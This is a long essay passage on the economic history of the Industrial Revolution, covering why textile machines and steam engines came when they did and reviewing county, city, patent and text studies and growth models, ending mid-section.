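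In *Is innovation in human nature?*, Howes argues that nobody made the shuttle earlier because it did not occur to them to try. In this view, people pick up the habit of improving things from others, and most people in history never met anyone who had it. Howes gives the example of a conference where name tags kept flipping over and hiding the names. Hundreds of people had a reason to fix this and a pen to do it with, but only one wrote their name on both sides. In the third part of *Why wasn't the Steam Engine Invented Earlier?*, Howes (2022) applies the same idea to steam, arguing that easy inventions can go unmade for decades or centuries because so few people try to improve things.

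If that is right, prices and property rights matter less than economists think, because people cannot respond to an incentive to invent if they never think of inventing. Howes also argues that Kay had no special incentive. Rivals copied his shuttle despite the patent, and angry weavers drove him out of the country. But Kay took out the patent, so he presumably expected to make money.

Five thousand years also exaggerates the wait for Kay's shuttle, which slides along a horizontal loom. European weavers adopted the horizontal treadle loom only around the eleventh century. Each weaver also needed several spinners to supply yarn, so faster weaving saved a fairly small part of the labour in a piece of cloth. Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, points out that an invention's lateness is puzzling only once the invention is technically possible and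 has a market. By this standard, the shuttle still looks about six centuries late.

The shuttle may also be unusual. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) discusses a survey in which the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether many inventions could have come earlier. The survey found that most could not have come much earlier. The aeroplane, for instance, was not possible until there was an engine that was powerful for its weight. If most people throughout history had failed to think of improving things, there should be many more cases like the shuttle. However, the survey covers only inventions that somebody eventually made, and nobody can count the easy ones that people are still missing.

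A shortage of inventive people doesn't easily explain the date either. One reader of Howes's essay quoted a British survey in which only 6 percent of people said they had modified or created a product in the previous three years, so inventors are a small minority even in a modern economy. Song China produced movable type and powered spinning machinery, which suggests that its craftsmen tried to improve things. Howes could reply that the habit of improving things spread further in eighteenth-century Britain than it ever had in China, but something else would have to explain why it spread there and at that time.

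### The spinning machines

The spinning jenny also used old parts. Hargreaves connected a row of spindles to a single wheel, and a sliding clamp drew out all the threads together. Europeans had the spinning wheel by about 1300, and a carpenter who knew it could have made a jenny. Whether the jenny would have been profitable before about 1700 depends on the disputed wage figures.

Arkwright's water frame was harder to make. It drew out cotton between pairs of rollers turning at different speeds, and gears kept the speeds in the right proportion. Allen traces these gears back to clocks. Medieval gears were mostly large, crude and wooden. The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens invented the pendulum clock in 1656 while looking for a way to find longitude at sea, and the demand for accurate clocks and watches grew. At that time a craftsman marked out each gear on a sheet of brass and cut the teeth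 with a file. Machines took over this work in the next few decades, and by the eighteenth century small metal gears were cheap, accurate and standardised. Arkwright employed clockmakers over five years to design the water frame.

Allen argues that the ideas behind these machines were often "banal" and that making them work was the expensive part. The history of roller spinning supports this, since Paul and Wyatt's failed machine used rollers about thirty years before Arkwright succeeded with the same basic idea. People had thought of mechanical spinning well before anyone could do it profitably, which is hard to reconcile with the view that inventions were late because nobody tried.

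### Macroinventions and microinventions

Mokyr's *The Lever of Riches* (1990) separates two kinds of invention. Macroinventions are radical new ideas that do not arise in response to economic incentives and may owe much to genius or luck. Microinventions are the many small improvements that make macroinventions useful. Crafts suggests that Abraham Darby's smelting of iron with coke in 1709 may have been a macroinvention. The Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon of 1783 was a dramatic success but had little economic effect because its market was so small.

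Allen uses the same terms as Mokyr but disagrees about what causes macroinventions. He defines a macroinvention as one that changes a process's costs by greatly changing how much labour, capital or fuel it uses. Prices can prompt such an invention, because it is profitable only where the thing it saves is expensive. If Mokyr is right, even someone who knew every British price could not have predicted from them when Darby or Newcomen would succeed, whereas if Allen is right, the date should follow the prices, with some delay for development.

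Darby's coke smelting fits Mokyr's account fairly well, since Chinese ironmakers had smelted with coke six centuries earlier. Newcomen needed both a market and luck. Microinventions are easier to predict because no single one is essential. Small changes by many engineers kept cutting the steam engine's fuel use, for example, and this progress was uneven but did not depend on any one of them. Crafts (2003) reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while the best engines of the early twentieth century burned 2 pounds.

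### Would losing one inventor have mattered?

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the things it depends on are in place, whoever makes it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton added the condition that enough people must also be working on the problem. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* recounts a famous example of simultaneous invention from 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone only a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray.

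A near tie between independent inventors suggests that an invention was due. Suppose that, once a device is possible, somebody independently invents it every ten years on average. The chance that a second inventor succeeds within a year of the first is then about 10 percent. If the average wait is a thousand years, the chance is about 0.1 percent.

Ogburn and Thomas's list cannot show how common simultaneous invention is because, as Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?*, they collected examples without surveying inventions as a whole. But Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of important technologies in which almost all had two or more inventors at nearly the same time, and notes that the exceptions often came from accidents. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton reanalysed Ogburn and Thomas's list and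 found inventors to be more or less interchangeable. However, many of the best-known cases date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when far more people were inventing than in 1700, so they are weaker evidence about a time when only a handful of people were working on steam.

Historians disagree about how exceptional Newcomen's achievement was. Forrester quotes three of them in *The Invention of the Steam Engine*. Dickinson thought the engine was little more than a combination of known parts. Burstall thought that if Newcomen had not built one, someone else would have "very soon afterwards", since Papin had nearly done so and failed only for lack of mechanical skill. Rolt thought the engine was a staggering advance for one man to make in ten to fourteen years.

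Burstall is probably right that someone else would have built a working engine if Newcomen had not, though "very soon" is optimistic. Papin, Savery and Newcomen all worked on condensing steam within about thirty years of one another, and Newcomen reportedly did not know of Savery's engine. But Papin had the idea and could not make it work, so a replacement would have needed unusual patience as well as a good workshop. A delay of a few decades seems more likely than one of a few centuries. In spinning, Paul and Wyatt, Hargreaves and Arkwright all built machines between the 1730s and the 1760s, so losing any one of them would probably have caused an even shorter delay. Weavers might have waited much longer for the flying shuttle without Kay, because it had been possible for centuries and no rival inventor is known.

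### Steam's slow effect on productivity

Inventing the steam engine earlier would not have brought the boom forward by as much. Crafts measured how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain, counting both the extra steam power available to each worker and the savings as that power got cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. With 9.7 million horsepower in use, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of national income. The savings added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth over those forty years.

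The middle column below shows Crafts's totals, which include railways. The last column compounds them to show how much steam raised output per worker over each whole period.

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth (percentage points a year) | Gain over the whole period (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 | 8.5 |
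| 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 13.2 |

Output per head grew by about 0.4 percent a year in the first period, and steam accounted for almost none of that growth. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power.

Mill owners had good reason to delay switching to steam, since water power was cheap and low-pressure engines burned a lot of coal. Arthur Woolf had pioneered high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall's tin mines, where coal was expensive, but they did not pay in textile mills until stronger boilers appeared in the 1840s. Engineers did not learn why high pressure saved fuel until around 1850, when physicists worked out the theory of heat. Railways spread faster. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and Britain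 had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s.

Crafts's working paper puts steam's peak effect on British growth about 80 years after Watt's patent, and the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts it about a hundred years after. Both figures fit a peak between 1850 and 1870. Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect on American growth. Crafts's method does not show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people might have invested the money in something else, and because new machines can help other industries in ways the method does not measure. Crafts thinks these unmeasured benefits were negligible before 1850, since inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power.

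### How early each invention could have come

The dates in the last column are rough estimates of when the necessary techniques existed, whether or not anyone would have made money from them.

| Invention | Actual date | What it had to wait for | Earliest plausible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle | 1733 | Horizontal loom | 1100 |
| Spinning jenny | 1760s | Spinning wheel | 1300 |
| Savery's pump | 1698 | Interest in condensing steam | Early 1600s |
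| Newcomen's engine | 1712 | Experiments with pistons and vacuums | 1650s |
| Water frame | 1769 | Cheap, accurate gears | 1700 |
| Watt's engine | 1769, in use from 1776 | Newcomen's engine and accurate boring | 1760s |
| High-pressure mill engine | 1840s | Strong, reliable boilers | Early 1800s |

The later steam engines had the least room to come earlier, because each one depended on experience with the engine before it and on better metalworking. Newcomen's engine could have come a little earlier. If Howes is right that an inventor could have reached the piston engine without Guericke and Papin, it could have come perhaps half a century earlier still, but not in 1500, when England had few deep coal mines to drain. The flying shuttle and the jenny were not tied to any particular period.

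Textile machines mattered most in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, and steam mattered most after 1830. So a boom in hand-powered spinning and weaving could have started in, say, 1500 or 1600, if people had wanted the machines and been able to sell the cloth. Efficient steam power would still have come much later, and the boom might have faded before then, as the Dutch boom did.

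## Regional and textual data: skill, knowledge, belief and capital

Many bursts of invention have faded, including the Dutch boom. Mokyr thinks the British one stands out because it kept going, and his explanation won him half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. He argues that science and craft began to advance each other, in a society open enough to change for the results to spread. Economists have tested parts of this argument, and a rival one about capital, by comparing counties, cities, patents and old books.

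### Mokyr's thesis

Knowing how to do something is different from knowing why it works. Mokyr defines a technique as a set of instructions, like a recipe. Craftsmen can find a good recipe by trial and error, but if nobody knows why it works, nobody can tell which changes are promising, and improvement soon stops. Mokyr describes the world before 1750 as one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". People then made important inventions but could not keep improving them for long.

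Craftsmen also helped scientists by giving them better instruments and new puzzles, such as the failed siphon that led to Torricelli's experiment on air pressure. Mokyr uses the term "useful knowledge" for knowledge of both nature and technique that people can apply to production.

This knowledge has to reach someone who can use it. A mill owner with a problem must find out whether anyone has solved it, locate the answer, pay for it and check that it is right. Mokyr calls these burdens "access costs". Printing, diagrams, shared mathematical symbols and skilled workers who moved from place to place all lowered them.

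The Nobel committee picked out two more conditions from Mokyr's work. A country needed mechanics skilled enough to turn ideas into working machines. It also had to accept new methods despite opposition from people whose skills or equipment they made worthless.

### Mechanics and wages in English counties

In the mid-eighteenth century Gloucestershire led England in making woollen cloth. By 1851 it was a backwater, and the factories of West Yorkshire dominated the trade. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda compared 41 English counties to find out why some industrialised and others declined. The study is partly a test of Mokyr's own thesis.

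Kelly and colleagues wanted to explain the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. To measure skill, they counted the men aged 60 or over in the 1851 census who were mechanics or toolmakers, grouped by county of birth. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates how the outcome varies with each factor while allowing for the others.

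Mechanical skill, low wages and access to markets together account for about 70 percent of the variation in textile share between counties. A county with 10 percent more mechanics had an estimated textile share about 21 percent larger, while one where farm labourers had earned 10 percent more in the 1760s had an estimated share about 44 percent smaller. Literacy, banks, water power and distance from coal add almost nothing to the explanation.

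The importance of mechanics makes sense because later machines were more complicated than the spinning jenny. Insurance contracts of the period divided a textile mill's equipment into "millwright's work", which supplied the power, and "clockmaker's work", which was the machinery. At one mill in 1799 the clockmaker's work was worth £950 and the millwright's £350. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken so many of London's clockmakers and instrument makers that he could hardly find men for ordinary jobs.

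But the men in the census trained a generation after Hargreaves and Arkwright built their machines. A boy born in Lancashire in the 1780s might have become a mechanic because the mills were hiring. Kelly and colleagues therefore used a measure of skill from before the mills, the fee that watchmakers charged for an apprenticeship between 1750 and 1780, which should have been low where many masters competed for boys. When they used only the differences in skill that these fees predict, the estimated effect of skill was larger but much less precise. The fees come from the records of the London watchmakers' guild, and about 80 percent of Lancashire's watchmakers never trained through it.

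The sample of forty-one counties is also small, and the results depend on which factors the calculation includes. An earlier study, *Roots of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2015), explained industrial employment by two other factors: small farms, which were associated with better diets and taller army recruits, and a dense rural population that already lived partly from industry. Fast-flowing water was a prerequisite in that study and literacy seemed to help, but neither mattered in the later study of textiles. In both studies, low wages predicted industry and distance from coal did not.

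Kelly and colleagues think that coal was vital because it gave metalworkers cheap heat, and that centuries of metalworking trained the mechanics. In their data, a county twice as far from a coalfield had roughly a quarter fewer mechanics. A calculation that controls for the number of mechanics therefore leaves out most of coal's effect. Coal also strongly predicts where heavy metalworking grew, while the number of mechanics doesn't.

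The county figures explain the old puzzle of why average real wages in England barely changed between the 1760s and the 1830s. Money wages and prices both rose by about 50 percent on average, but money wages rose by 80 to 90 percent in the industrial counties and by only 15 to 25 percent in the farming ones. After inflation, northern workers were 20 to 27 percent better off and many southern workers were about a fifth poorer.

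### What low northern wages mean for the price explanation

The lower-wage north used machines before the high-wage south did. Of all the regional findings, this is the hardest to reconcile with Allen's price explanation, in which expensive labour was the reason to invent machines.

The wage comparison with France could still explain why building a mill made sense in England at all, because deciding whether to mechanise is different from deciding where. Merchants sold cloth across the whole country, so someone who had decided to build a mill had good reason to put it where labour was cheap. However, the relevant English wage is then Lancashire's, not London's. Northern building labourers earned only about half as much as Londoners, so the wage gap with France that could explain mechanisation is much smaller than the gap between London and Paris.

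Skill also affected prices. Kelly and colleagues report that highly skilled workers cost considerably less in England than in France, which is why English artisans kept crossing the Channel for better pay. Because mechanics built the machines, their lower pay in England may partly explain why a spinning jenny cost so much less there than in France. Some of the effect Allen attributes to prices may therefore be due to the skilled mechanics Mokyr emphasizes.

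### Readers of the *Encyclopédie*

Mokyr's argument is about both mechanics and people who followed science. The second group is hard to count, but Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, found a way to do it for France using subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the great reference work of the French Enlightenment. About half of its thousands of engraved plates showed manufacturing, including machines for cutting cloth and draining mines. One of the publishers kept a list of all the subscriptions to the best-known edition, printed between 1777 and 1779.

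Squicciarini and Voigtländer matched the list to 193 French cities. Eighty-five had subscribers, from 0.5 per thousand inhabitants in Strasbourg to 16.3 in Valence. Cities with subscribers typically grew by about 67 percent between 1750 and 1850, compared with about 32 percent for cities of similar size without any. The number of subscribers mattered too. After allowing for ports, rivers, universities and early printing, a city with a high density of subscribers grew about 35 percent more than one with none.

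French districts with higher ordinary literacy, measured by the share of men who could sign their names, were richer both before and after industrialisation, but their cities did not grow faster. Total book sales did not predict growth either, so rich towns buying more of everything probably doesn't explain the result.

A survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847 gives a hint of how this worked. Squicciarini and Voigtländer used wages to measure the firms' productivity. Compared with places that had no subscribers, places near the top of the range had wages 2 to 8 percent higher in traditional industries, and a further 10 to 14 percent higher in industries where inventors were active. One would expect this if well-read owners were quicker to adopt new machines.

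Subscribers were not randomly distributed across cities, though, and people who could afford the *Encyclopédie* could also afford to invest, so wealth might explain the growth. Squicciarini and Voigtländer partly address this by finding that cities with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers, and that the effect was strongest in industries that needed fewer expensive engines. They accept that something else, such as local culture, could have caused both the subscriptions and the growth.

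The study's most useful result for the question of timing is that between 1700 and 1750, the cities that later had many subscribers grew no faster than the rest. Yet many of them already had scientific societies and had been producing scientists for centuries. Their educated people began to affect growth only when there were new machines to adopt. French readers were also following Britain, and more than 10,000 English artisans worked in France in the early nineteenth century. The study therefore explains which French cities caught up first much better than it explains why industrialization began.

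### Wealth from slavery

Historians of empire emphasize the money that Britons made from enslaved people, rather than skill or knowledge. In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and set aside £20 million to compensate the owners, but nothing for the people they had enslaved. The owners' compensation claims record where in Britain they lived. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2022) uses these records to compare places with more and less of this wealth.

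Before slaveholding expanded in the 1640s, the places that later had more slavery wealth looked much like those that later had less. By the 1830s, the places with more slavery wealth had less farming and more valuable property, and they were closer to cotton mills. Industrial profits might have paid for the plantations, however, so Heblich and colleagues looked for differences in slaveholding that arose by chance. Bad weather lengthened some slave voyages, and more captives died on them. Traders who had such voyages were more likely to leave the business, and the areas their families came from had fewer slaveholders in 1833 and industrialised less.

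Heblich and colleagues use a model fitted to these data to estimate that slavery wealth raised Britain's national income by about 3.5 percent, and local income in the most exposed places by more than 40 percent. At the growth rates Crafts estimates for the period, 3.5 percent is about ten years' growth in output per head. That is a large effect for a single source of capital, but too small to change the century in which the Industrial Revolution happened.

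The local comparison is firmer than the national figure, which depends on the model's assumptions about how capital and workers moved around the country. The estimate also leaves out much of what slavery contributed, because British compensation records do not cover the enslaved people in the United States who grew most of Lancashire's cotton in the nineteenth century.

More capital would have made machines cheaper to finance, which fits the price explanation but fits less easily with the county study, in which places with more banks had no more textile workers. Both findings can hold if early mill owners raised money from relatives and partners, as many did.

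### Why these comparisons explain location better than timing

Using rounded numbers and leaving out market access, the county result amounts to this:

t = c + 2s − 6w

Here t is the logarithm of a county's textile share, s the logarithm of its share of mechanics and w the logarithm of its wage. The constant c contains everything the counties had in common, such as Parliament, the state of science, the price of imported cotton and the invention of a spinning machine. If any of these had doubled the textile industry in every county, c would have been higher, but the coefficients 2 and −6 would have stayed the same. Comparing counties measures the effects of skill and wages by cancelling out c, but the date of the Industrial Revolution depends mostly on the factors in c.

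The formula also cannot be scaled up to the whole country. It implies that if every county had had 10 percent more mechanics, every county would have had a textile share about 21 percent larger. But the mills sold to many of the same customers, so the north gained partly by taking business from the south. The same problem affects studies of cities, since people who move to a growing city leave other places.

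Kelly and colleagues offer an explanation of the timing based on a model rather than on the county data. In the 2015 version, scientific knowledge rises slowly, and a region can use it only if its workers are capable enough. When knowledge passes a certain level, the better-fed and better-trained north suddenly begins to adopt it, and the south follows later. A slow build-up can therefore produce an abrupt change, but the date depends on how fast science advances, which the model does not explain.

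Evidence about the date has to come from following a possible cause through time. Studies of printing, engineers and the language of progress all do this to some extent.

### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Over the next fifty years the price of books fell by two-thirds, as large a drop as any before the nineteenth century. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) examines whether the cities that had a press by 1500 grew faster afterwards.

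Dittmar compared 495 European cities and found that those with early printing presses grew about 21 percent more between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without them. The cities with early presses had not grown significantly faster in the century before.

Printers might have chosen cities that were about to flourish anyway, so Dittmar uses distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of printing. Printers kept their trade secret. Casting good type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and nobody is known to have published instructions until 1540. Almost all the early printers were Germans who had learned from Gutenberg's circle, and they tended to settle nearer home. Each doubling of the distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of having a press by 1500 by about 4 percentage points. Using only the differences in printing that distance predicts, Dittmar estimates that a press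 raised a city's growth over the century by about 78 percent.

That figure is very uncertain, with a statistical range from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's size. Cities near Mainz were also near the Rhine trade and the heart of the Reformation, either of which could explain some of the effect. Dittmar found no similar effect for distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, which makes those alternatives less likely but does not rule them out. Dittmar's later *New media, competition and growth* uses a different accident, the early deaths of printers, which brought new firms into a city and made its book trade more competitive.

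Printing may be relevant to the date because technical knowledge could not circulate cheaply in Europe before it. But most of the gain in Dittmar's data came from ports. In other cities the effect was about 10 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Presses printed hundreds of textbooks on commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping, which taught merchants to calculate interest, exchange rates and profit shares. Dittmar thinks printing did less to spread industrial techniques, because those mostly travelled with skilled workers. This pattern looks more like the commercial growth of an efflorescence than the start of an industrial revolution.

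Printing does not help explain why Britain went first. By 1500, 56 cities in Italy, 40 in Germany and 39 in France had presses, compared with three in England.

### The language of progress

Mokyr also claims that educated people came to believe that knowledge could improve material life and that trying to improve it was worthwhile. Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues looked for this belief in 173,031 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900 (*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress in the Run-up to the Industrial Revolution*, 2023). They used a computer to sort the texts by subject, based on which words tend to appear together, and to measure how much of their language concerned progress.

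In the textual data, the language of science separated from the language of religion from the seventeenth century. Scientific books became more oriented towards progress during the Enlightenment. Books about industry also did, starting in the seventeenth century, especially those that combined science with political economy. Optimism about progress was therefore strongest in practical books, as we would expect from Mokyr's thesis.

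Unlike the comparison of counties, the textual evidence is dated, and its dates closely match the finding by Bouscasse and colleagues that English productivity began to grow around 1600. But if the economy was already growing in the early seventeenth century, writers may have written about improvement because they could see it around them. Knowing whether the language changed before productivity did would help show whether the writing encouraged growth or reflected it, but neither series is precise enough to establish the order.

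Fewer books survive from the early centuries, and the meaning of a word such as "improvement" can change over four hundred years. The lack of a comparison with other countries is a bigger problem. If French or Dutch books became just as hopeful at the same time, belief in progress could help explain why the Industrial Revolution came to north-western Europe when it did, but not why Britain led. Printed books also record the views of people who wrote and published, which a clockmaker in Lancashire may not have shared.

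### The rise of the engineer

Each engineer combined the two halves of Mokyr's thesis. In 1818, Henry Robinson Palmer told the first meeting of what became the Institution of Civil Engineers that an engineer mediated between the philosopher and the working mechanic, and had to understand the language of both. *The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon, 2022) traced the profession through 11,243 British patents from 1700 to 1849, linking patents by the same person.

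Hardly any patentees called themselves engineers before 1760. By the first decade of the nineteenth century, about 10 percent of patents had an engineer among their inventors, and by the 1840s about 20 percent. A dictionary of notable Britons, which includes people who never took out a patent, shows a similar rise in engineers among those born after 1750.

Part of this could be a change of fashion in job titles. In 1744 the scientist J. T. Desaguliers warned readers about "Engineers and Projectors" who drew people into ruinous schemes, and a respectable inventor might well have avoided the word "engineer". But engineers also worked differently, producing more patents each than any other group, in more fields and more often with partners. Joseph Bramah first patented as a cabinet maker in 1778 and began to call himself an engineer in 1795, after which his inventions included a beer engine,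 a planing machine and a fountain pen. Hanlon finds that inventors in general became more productive once they took the title. However, successful inventors may have been more likely to take it, so the title need not have caused their success.

France saw no such rise between 1791 and 1843. Manufacturers continued to dominate French patents, and many of the engineers who did patent there were British. Hanlon can therefore compare Britain with a country where the proposed cause was weaker and industrialisation came later, a comparison missing from the study of English books.

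Engineers appeared too late in Britain to have caused the growth that began around 1600, and they were too few to explain the first spinning machines. Demand for the new machines probably created much of the profession. In Hanlon's explanation of what happened next, once some people could make a living by inventing, they specialised and got better at it, and more inventions gave more people a reason to join them. That would help explain why British growth did not fade as Dutch growth had.

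The way people invented changed gradually. In Britain, engineers' share of patents took about eighty years to rise from almost nothing to a fifth. A Hoover Institution essay based on Hanlon's paper treats this change as a possible but limited precedent for AI changing how people develop technology.

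## Growth models: was a takeoff bound to happen?

In Hanlon's account of engineers, each new invention gave more people a reason to take up inventing. Economists have built models in which a similar feedback loop runs through all of human history. These models follow an economy through time, so they can produce both a takeoff and its date, which a comparison of counties can't. In several of them, slow growth turns into fast growth without any outside push, while in others the takeoff depends on luck or a sudden gain in land.

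### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) makes the Malthusian assumption that population grows until income is back at subsistence, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. It also assumes that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it, and a whole continent can copy the design of a plough even though only one farmer at a time can use the plough itself.

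Let P be population, A the level of technology and g the inventiveness of the average person. The assumption about ideas is

growth rate of A = g × P

If land's share in production is α, technology that is 1 percent better can feed 1/α percent more people. With a land share of one third, that is 3 percent. The growth rate of population is therefore gP/α. Writing k for g/α, the number of people added each year is

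dP/dt = kP²

In ordinary compound growth the right side would be kP, and the growth rate would never change. Here the growth rate is kP, which rises with population. Dividing both sides by P² and integrating over time gives

P(t) = P₀ / (1 − kP₀t)

where P₀ is the population at the start. Growing from P to 2P takes 1/(2kP) years. By then there are twice as many people, so the next doubling takes half as long.

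Suppose a population's first doubling takes 4,000 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 8,000 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite population. The population doubles only three times in the first 7,000 years, and every later doubling falls in the last thousand. With compound growth, a population that doubled every 4,000 years would only have quadrupled by year 8,000. Growth is called hyperbolic when its rate rises with the size of the thing growing. On a chart, it looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises almost vertically.

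The formula can reach infinity at a finite date without the square. If the growth rate rises in proportion to P^b, each doubling takes 1/2^b as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total for any b above zero. If the first doubling takes 4,000 years, the formula reaches infinity after about 13,700 years when b is one half, compared with 8,000 when b is one. Kremer's estimates of b from world population range from 0.9 to 1.4, though economists dispute whether the world data follow a single curve of this kind.

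In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers fitted a similar equation to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer assumed they were joking. Population growth has instead been slowing since about 1970.

Kremer's fuller model explains the slowdown in population growth. When technology improves slowly, population keeps up and income per head stays flat. But people can raise children only so fast, so income per head rises once technology improves faster than population can grow. Above a certain income, people have fewer children. In this model, the takeoff in income per head therefore ends the hyperbolic growth of population.

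### How firmly the model fixes a date

The formula reaches infinity 1/(kP₀) years after the start, so halving either inventiveness or the starting population doubles the wait. Kremer's main estimate of k is about half a percentage point of yearly growth for each billion people. With the 5.3 billion people of 1990 as the starting population, the formula reaches infinity in about 2026, the same year von Foerster found. With the 4 million people of 10,000 BC, it does so only after AD 37,000, because early populations grew much faster than an equation fitted mostly to recent growth implies. The model gives a good reason for growth to speed up, but the date it predicts can move by tens of thousands of years depending on the starting point.

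Isolated societies provide a better test. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the regions with more land should have advanced faster. Kremer chose k to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and then calculated what the same k implied elsewhere.

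| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.031 |

The four regions' technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their land area, which had a 1 in 24 chance of happening at random. The Tasmanians even lost the ability to make bone tools. But the model puts population density in the Americas about six times too low, and the k that fits the Old World is more than six times the k that fits world population growth. Four regions are also a very small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

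Kremer argues that ideas travel between countries, even if slowly, so technological progress depends on the number of people in contact with one another. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology that others invented. The model therefore applies to the whole Old World and does not predict which country industrialises first, so China's large population does not imply that it should have led. Even if crowding made people poorer and so less inventive, adding people would reduce the total number of inventions only if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income, assuming land's share of output is one third.

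### Schooling and smaller families

Kremer takes as given that richer people have fewer children. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, propose a mechanism that also speeds up the takeoff in their model. Parents divide their limited time between having more children and educating the ones they have. Where farming has not changed for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents, so schooling brings almost no benefit. When methods keep changing, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and children who can judge new methods do better. Parents therefore have fewer children and teach them more in response to faster change, rather than higher income.

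In Galor and Weil's model, population is small for thousands of years, technology improves slowly, nobody pays for education, and income hardly changes. They call this a "pseudo steady state" because population is still growing slowly, and the pace of invention rises with it. Eventually invention is fast enough to make schooling worthwhile. Educated people invent more, which raises the return on schooling further. Population growth first accelerates, because families can afford more children, and then falls as parents spend more on each child.

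This order of events fits Europe fairly well. Total output in western Europe grew by 0.3 percent a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6 percent from 1700 to 1820, and population growth absorbed about two-thirds of the increase in both periods. Later, average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Births per thousand women of childbearing age fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

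Most of that schooling came too late to have started the Industrial Revolution. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda also compared counties and found that mechanical skill helped explain where textile mills grew, but literacy did not. Apprenticeships are a form of education too, so the mechanism could have worked through workshops before schools. But the evidence for this mechanism is much stronger for the later nineteenth century, when it may have sustained growth, than for the 1760s. Galor and Weil do not calculate when schooling should have become worthwhile, so their model gives no date to test.

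### Factories waiting to become profitable

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) models an economy that always has two ways of making the same goods. Farms use land, labour and capital, while factories use only labour and capital. Both methods improve at a steady rate, which the model takes as given. At first the factory method is so unproductive that nobody uses it. Population growth cancels the gains from every improvement in farming, so wages stay flat.

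It becomes worth opening a factory when

F > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1 − θ))^(1−θ)

F is the factory's productivity, w the wage, r the cost of renting capital, and θ capital's share in factory production. The right side is the cost of the labour and capital needed to make one unit of output if F were 1. As long as everyone farms, population growth keeps w and r constant, and therefore the right side too. F rises every year, so it eventually reaches that level, however low it starts. Workers then move into factories, which need no land, so population growth lowers wages less than before. Hansen and Prescott conclude that the transition is inevitable.

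The date of the first factory depends on how unproductive factory technology is at first and how quickly it improves. If factory goods would initially cost 20 times their selling price to make, and the technology improves by 0.5 percent a year, the first factory opens after about 600 years. At 0.25 percent a year, it opens after about 1,200 years.

Allen makes the same comparison for a single machine, the spinning jenny. He holds the technology fixed and lets wages rise until the machine is profitable, while Hansen and Prescott hold wages fixed and let the technology improve. In England wages rose and technology improved, which is one reason the date of the Industrial Revolution is so hard to explain.

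The weakest assumption in Hansen and Prescott's model is that factory technology improves steadily for centuries before anyone uses it. Some techniques did develop that way. Clockmaking, for example, supplied the gears for Arkwright's spinning machine. But steam engines improved largely because mines were using them, and a method that improves only with use might never become good enough for anyone to adopt. The model also leaves out guilds, governments and other institutions that might block a new method.

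Their model does correctly predict that land loses importance after the takeoff, as happened in England. In the United States, the value of farmland fell from 88 percent of annual national output in 1870 to 9 percent in 1990.

### Jones's simulations

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999; journal version 2001) is the fullest attempt to attach dates to the loop between people and ideas. In its model, people choose how much to work and how many children to have, and some workers look for ideas instead of making goods. Institutions such as patents, prizes and secure property determine the share of output that goes to inventors, which in equilibrium equals the share of the workforce looking for ideas.

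New ideas in each period depend on the number of people looking for them and on the ideas already known:

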